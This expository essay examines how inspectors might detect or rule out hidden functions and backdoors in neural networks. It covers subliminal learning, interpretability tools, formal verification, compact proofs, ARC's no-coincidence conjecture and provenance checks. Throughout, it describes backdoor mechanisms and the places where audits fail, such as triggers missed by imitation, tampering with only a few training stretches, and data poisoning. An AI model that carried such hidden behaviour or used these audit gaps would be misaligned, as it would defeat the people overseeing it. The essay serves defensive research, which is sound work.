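### Unfamiliar regularities

These effects probably arise from statistical regularities in the data and the starting weights, and may seem mysterious only because they are unfamiliar. Models' behaviour on the anomalous tokens, for example, once looked inexplicable but can now be predicted from how often each token appeared in training.

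The number lists in subliminal learning also contain measurable evidence of the trait. Amram's method for detecting secret instructions, in which a pretrained model scores text against descriptions of its possible authors, works on number sequences from a model told that it loved owls and a model told that it loved trains. The score ranked a single owl sequence above a single train sequence 62% of the time. When the scores of 30 sequences were added together, this rose to 96%. Two chatbots that were given the same sequences and both prompts reached only 61% and 68%.

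But every check an inspector can run may still miss a real regularity. Amram's method works only for a trait that somebody already suspects. It also did worse, at 70%, when distinguishing owl sequences from those of a model with no special prompt, a task closer to an inspector's real problem. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that can identify subliminal traits and stop them from passing to a student without harming the student's performance on the task, so better checks for this kind of data may be coming.

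The effect of training data depends on the model that learns from it, so inspecting the data will not always be enough to predict that effect. The same number lists might give one student model a preference for owls and leave another unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) therefore describes subliminal learning as a hard-to-predict form of generalisation.

How much an inspector can detect also depends on what she already knows. When Amram scored number sequences using the model that wrote them and the exact secret prompts, ten sequences were enough to separate a love of owls from a love of eagles perfectly. Scoring with the pretrained model and only general descriptions of the two traits gave 84% accuracy with 30 sequences.

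## What reading, testing and controlling the weights can rule out

Amram's method could detect a preference for owls because somebody already suspected one. A company that wants to assure customers that a model has no hidden functions has a harder job, because it must rule out behaviours and inputs that nobody has thought of. Anyone can confirm that a model has a backdoor by sending it one working trigger, but no comparably short piece of evidence shows that a model has no backdoors.

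A narrower claim is easier to justify. "This loan network never approves anyone who earns $19,000 or less" specifies a behaviour and a range of inputs, so an inspector knows what she has to prove. Testing will rarely be enough. Running n tests without a failure only puts the failure rate below about 3/n, and the best tool in AuditBench found the planted behaviour in 58% of audits. To do better, she has to work out what the weights compute or find out how they got their values.

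### Reading the weights

A single activation in a language model rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activations. It converts each list of activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then approximates the original list from the few nonzero features. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

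The rebuilt list never exactly matches the original, and the difference is called the reconstruction error. Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the autoencoder returns (3, 3). The error is (0, 1). Its squared size is 1, and the original's is 3² + 4² = 25, so 4% is missing. Even a small part of the activations can matter. Gurnee and colleagues found that only 6% to 7% of the variation in a concept's activations came from the part that mattered most for what the model reported. A hidden function could lie entirely in the part that an autoencoder fails to rebuild.

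An attribution graph uses features to trace the steps from one prompt to one answer. The graphs of Haiku published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread were satisfying for only about a quarter of prompts, and even a perfect graph covers only its own prompt. In the loan network, a complete graph for an online applicant would leave out a₂, because a₂ multiplies an input of zero. An inspector would therefore learn nothing from it about how the network handles paper forms.

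Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make networks easier to read by setting all but the largest weights to zero at each training step. In their sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. They trained the networks on Python code, chose 20 simple tasks, and looked for the smallest part of the network that could do each one. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

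One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit for this task used nine connections. One neuron detected an opening mark, another distinguished single marks from double ones, and a later component copied this information to the end of the text. For their circuits in general, the researchers found that a network could still do the task when they froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, and did much worse when they removed the circuit.

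Another circuit counted brackets to decide whether a list was inside another list. It averaged a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, which suggested that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The researchers tried long lists, and the network failed on them, as did ordinary networks of similar ability. Reading the weights led the researchers to a fault they might otherwise have found only by luck.

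The same study is much weaker evidence that a network contains nothing else. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them. Some of those parts also respond to other things in ordinary code. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

Gao and colleagues call sparse networks "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. Keeping sparse networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult, and even small language models now have billions of weights.

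To get round this, the researchers have begun training sparse networks to imitate existing ordinary ones, using small translators to convert between the two networks' activations. But a network trained to imitate another on ordinary text may not learn its hidden behaviour, so an inspector who read only the sparse copy might find nothing wrong. Haselhorst and colleagues relied on the same limitation when they trained a clean model to match a suspect one on prompts without the trigger.

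A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such networks can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary networks. But explaining a substantial fraction would not be enough to certify a model. In the loan network, an inspector who had explained five of the six weights could still have missed the weight of 3 that let paper applicants through.

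### Proving a rule for every input

Formal verification proves that a network obeys a rule on every input in a given range. Suppose the bank tries to repair the loan network by setting a₁ and p to 1 and q to −3, while leaving the other weights alone:

A = max(0, x₁ + 3x₂)

B = max(0, x₂)

score = A − 3B

The three extra points for paper should now cancel out. The bank wants proof that nobody who earns $19,000 or less scores 2, so x₁ lies between 0 and 1.9. A verifier, which is a program that searches for such proofs, might proceed as follows:

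1. It works out the limits of each neuron. Since x₂ lies between 0 and 1, A lies between 0 and 4.9, and B between 0 and 1.
2. It combines the highest A with the lowest B, which gives a score of 4.9. This is above 2, so the rule remains unproven. The estimate is too high because A reaches 4.9 only for paper forms, while B is 0 only for online ones.
3. It splits the problem in two. For online forms, A is at most 1.9 and B is 0, so the score is at most 1.9. For paper forms, A is at most 4.9 and B is 1, so the score is at most 4.9 − 3 = 1.9.

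Both limits are below 2, so the rule holds for every income in the range, including untested ones. Without the repair, the paper case would have led the verifier to a counterexample, such as the applicant with no income who scored 2.5.

In larger networks, verifiers often split the problem into cases according to what each neuron does. A neuron either outputs 0 or passes on its sum, and once the verifier has fixed which one every neuron does, the network reduces to linear formulas. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ cases. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to avoid collisions and are one of the best-known test problems, have 300 neurons each and therefore up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and four colleagues, made such networks manageable by avoiding most of the splits. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the method allows a neuron's input and output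 to be temporarily inconsistent, corrects them as it runs, and splits only where it has to.

No method can be fast on every network unless an efficient algorithm exists for all NP-complete problems. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input breaks a rule like the bank's is NP-complete, as is Guo, Wu and Weinberger's search for a secret reordering. The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Take the condition "P is true, or Q is true, or R is false", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron

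max(0, R − P − Q)

outputs 1 for the only combination that breaks the condition, which is R true and the others false, and 0 for all the rest. Give each condition in the puzzle a neuron like this and add up their outputs. The total can be 0 only if some combination satisfies every condition at once. Two more neurons per letter can penalise values between 0 and 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the total can reach 0 would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

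Suppose the supplier's network has the signature backdoor and breaks the bank's rule only for applications with a valid signature. A sound verifier cannot prove that the network follows the rule, because it doesn't. The verifier also cannot efficiently find a counterexample, because that would mean forging a signature. It will therefore run out of time, and the bank will get no answer rather than a false assurance. But verifiers also run out of time on many networks without a backdoor, so the bank could not conclude from a timeout that anything was wrong.

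### The sizes that verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 verifiers on networks that ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. The best verifier settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the rule in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. ACAS Xu problems once took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows just under two minutes for each.

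The largest of these networks is about a sixtieth the size of an 8-billion-weight language model. The results are also less general than the network sizes suggest, because many of the rules concern tiny changes to a single input. For example, a verifier might have to prove that a picture keeps its label when each pixel changes by at most 2 parts in 255. Such a proof would not rule out the red-square backdoor, because the square changes a few pixels by a large amount. Some of the competition's rules cover a network's whole range of inputs, but one such set uses networks with two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 weights.

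Even for small changes, it is hard to prove that a classifier's answer will stay the same. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained to make such proofs possible. One of them classified 83.5% of its test pictures correctly, but the verifier could prove that the answer would survive small changes for only 66.0%. For 6.6% of the pictures, the verifier had reached no result after 1,000 seconds.

Transformers are even harder to verify. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. One benchmark concerns language, including whether a system recognises when someone asks if it is a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights then classifies the list. The proofs cover only this small network, so they cannot rule out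 a trigger hidden in the language model.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up gave no such answers. Two researchers built it in two months, mostly by having Claude write the code. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

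For a chatbot, the rule is also hard to state. A program can test whether "the score is below 2", but nobody has a similar formula for "the answer does not mislead the user". With a powerful enough verifier, an inspector could prove that a model never writes a particular sentence, but she would have to think of that sentence first.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Understanding how a network works can make a proof of its performance much shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million, are few enough for a computer to check them all.

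The networks solved the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attended to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplied the attention it got by about 3.4, so a 13 got roughly 40 times as much attention as a 10. The researchers used this explanation to prove that the networks reach at least a certain accuracy.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
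|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the network's internal paths and check each one | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the full explanation of attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second method needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. It works because, once the paths are separate, checking the sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last, and one other) covers all the rest. The third method needs even less computation but proves a much lower accuracy, although the networks themselves perform just as well. This drop in proven accuracy measures what the explanation leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to judge any explanation of a network, since a better explanation should give a shorter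 proof or a tighter bound.

Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. Suppose 100 unexplained parts of a network can each move a score by up to 0.1 in either direction. If their effects are independent, they will mostly cancel and typically total around 1. A proof must cover the worst case, in which they all move the score the same way and the total is 10. In a deep network, errors like these build up from one part to the next until the proof guarantees nothing.

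When looking for a backdoor, it would be a mistake to assume that the errors cancel, because an attacker could choose the weights so that the small effects add up on his trigger. The assumption might be reasonable for an ordinary estimate of accuracy.

A proven lower bound on accuracy also leaves room for a backdoor. A network proven to be at least 95.31% accurate could be wrong on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and a backdoor needs only one. To rule out a trigger, the proof would have to show that the network is right on every sequence, or at least that none of its mistakes is the kind the inspector is worried about.

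### Whether good behaviour always has an explanation

This work on explanations assumes that an explanation exists. Some networks may behave well for no reason that can be written down more briefly than the network itself. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a 2025 Alignment Research Center post by Eric Neyman, offers a precise conjecture that suggests otherwise. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that when an outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

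The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn a string of bits into another string of the same length and never give two inputs the same output. Take strings of 30 bits and consider the following property: no input that ends in ten zeros gives an output that ends in ten zeros. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 of them to do so. The chance that none does is about

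(1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576 ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

A circuit with this property almost certainly has it for a reason. For example, it might flip every bit, which turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

The conjecture is that there is an efficient checking program that takes a circuit and a short hint, accepts every circuit with the property when given the right hint, and rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the hint. For the bit-flipping circuit, the hint could be that it flips every bit.

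If the checker had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever a solution to a puzzle is easy to check, the absence of a solution also has a short proof that is easy to check. Most computer scientists doubt this claim. The conjecture avoids the equivalence by requiring only strong evidence, so the checker may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property.

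Those mistakes matter for hidden functions. Suppose someone alters the bit-flipping circuit so that a single input ending in ten zeros gives an output ending in ten zeros. The property no longer holds, but the circuit is far from random, and the conjecture does not require the checker to reject it. So even if the conjecture is true, it does not provide a way to certify that a network has no trigger.

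It also does not provide a way to find the hints. If someone obfuscated the bit-flipping circuit, the hint could be the original circuit and a record of how they obfuscated it. The checker could repeat the procedure and compare the results. But an inspector who received only the obfuscated circuit might have no way to reconstruct the hint.

The conjecture would give ARC a reason to think that its wider project can succeed. The project starts from the fact that a trained network does far better on its training data than a random network, which is a surprising property in Gowers's sense. ARC wants an explanation of that success that a computer could use, even if no person could follow it. One use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which Mark Xu of ARC discusses in an interview with Filan (2023). It aims to notice when something strange happens inside a network, such as a normal-looking answer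 being produced in an unusual way. Like Christiano and colleagues' defender, this method would judge inputs as they arrive, without having to find the trigger in advance.

There is little evidence for the conjecture so far. Neyman says in a comment that ARC experimented with small reversible circuits and that those with the property had very obvious structure. Large circuits could be different. ARC thinks the conjecture is probably impossible to prove even if it is true, and would consider changing its research direction if somebody disproved it.

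ARC has since concentrated on a more practical aim, which it describes in *Competing with sampling*. The idea is that analysing a network's structure should give estimates at least as good as any obtained by running it on random inputs. This could help with rare failures, because nobody can tell a failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion after 10,000 tests without a failure. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton reports that methods using a network's internals beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. The work has since moved to simpler networks with random weights, which are very different from a commercial chatbot.

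### Checking where the weights came from

An inspector who knows how a network got its weights may not need to understand them. Suppose the bank has checked one copy of a network and trusts it, then later downloads another. It can compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight does. If the fingerprints match, nobody has tampered with the new copy. This check would expose a signature backdoor added to the new copy, although no efficient test of the network's outputs could.

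According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft showed in November 2026 that small edits to a model's weights can hide a behaviour and that reliable detection requires the original weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, said that advanced AI agents can notice unusual edits when asked to look, but that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

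A fingerprint doesn't help when someone has fine-tuned the model for a legitimate reason, because fine-tuning can slightly alter billions of weights and the file will no longer match the original. The bank can still compare the two versions' behavior, or their activations, which is how Minder and colleagues inferred the subject of a model's fine-tuning. It can also ask for provenance records listing the original model, the data, the code and the random seed, with a fingerprint for each.

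The person who keeps the training records could make mistakes or falsify them, so a client may want to verify that the training happened as described. The client could repeat the training, but that costs as much as the original and may not give the same weights. When Chang and colleagues repeated a run with the same data and seed, the new models failed on noticeably different jailbreaks, probably because of rounding. An auditor would have to fix the exact order of the arithmetic or accept small differences, which a dishonest trainer could use to hide small changes.

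Repeating only part of the training takes less computation but is easier to evade. Suppose the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, which divides the training into 1,000 stretches, and the auditor repeats 50 stretches chosen at random. If the trainer tampered with 100 stretches, she will almost certainly catch him. If he tampered with only one, her chance of catching him is 5%, and she would have to repeat 950 stretches to raise it to 95%.

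An auditor who repeated the training with the supplier's own random numbers would miss the random-feature backdoor, because the supplier tampered only with those numbers. The client can prevent such tampering by helping to choose them. For example, the bank and the supplier could each seal a number from 0 to 99 in an envelope, then open both envelopes, add the numbers and keep the last two digits. If the bank chose 38 and the supplier 75, the result is 13. If either of them chose at random, the other cannot influence the result. With much longer numbers, the same procedure gives a seed from which a standard generator can produce all the random weights.

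The supplier should also commit to the data and the code before anyone opens the envelopes, so that he can't choose them to suit the seed. These precautions would block the backdoors that depend on tampered random numbers. Bogdanov and colleagues' networks would still contain colliding inputs, but nobody would hold the secret pattern needed to find them.

None of these checks helps if honest training produced the hidden function. The loan network's stray 3 was a random starting weight. A copy of that network would have the right fingerprint, its records would be accurate, and an auditor who repeated the training would get the same 3. Poisoned data can pass in the same way, because if 250 documents in the training text make a model respond to a trigger, repeating the training faithfully will produce the same response. Provenance can show that nobody changed the weights or departed from the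 procedure, but the client still has to find out what the model learned.

Comparing a model with a second one trained on the same data would not establish whether the first has a hidden function. The 100 copies of BERT differed without any tampering, but all of them had the same fault with passive sentences.

Where the correct answers have a simple structure, the bank could instead use the cleaning methods of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, which correct errors of any origin without finding them. For AI agents that can run commands, Microsoft also recommends limiting what a hidden behaviour could do, through measures such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs, running its code in isolation and requiring a person to approve its most consequential actions. These limits would stop an agent from sending out a password file it has no permission to open, but they would not stop a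 chatbot from giving subtly biased advice, because it is allowed to give advice.
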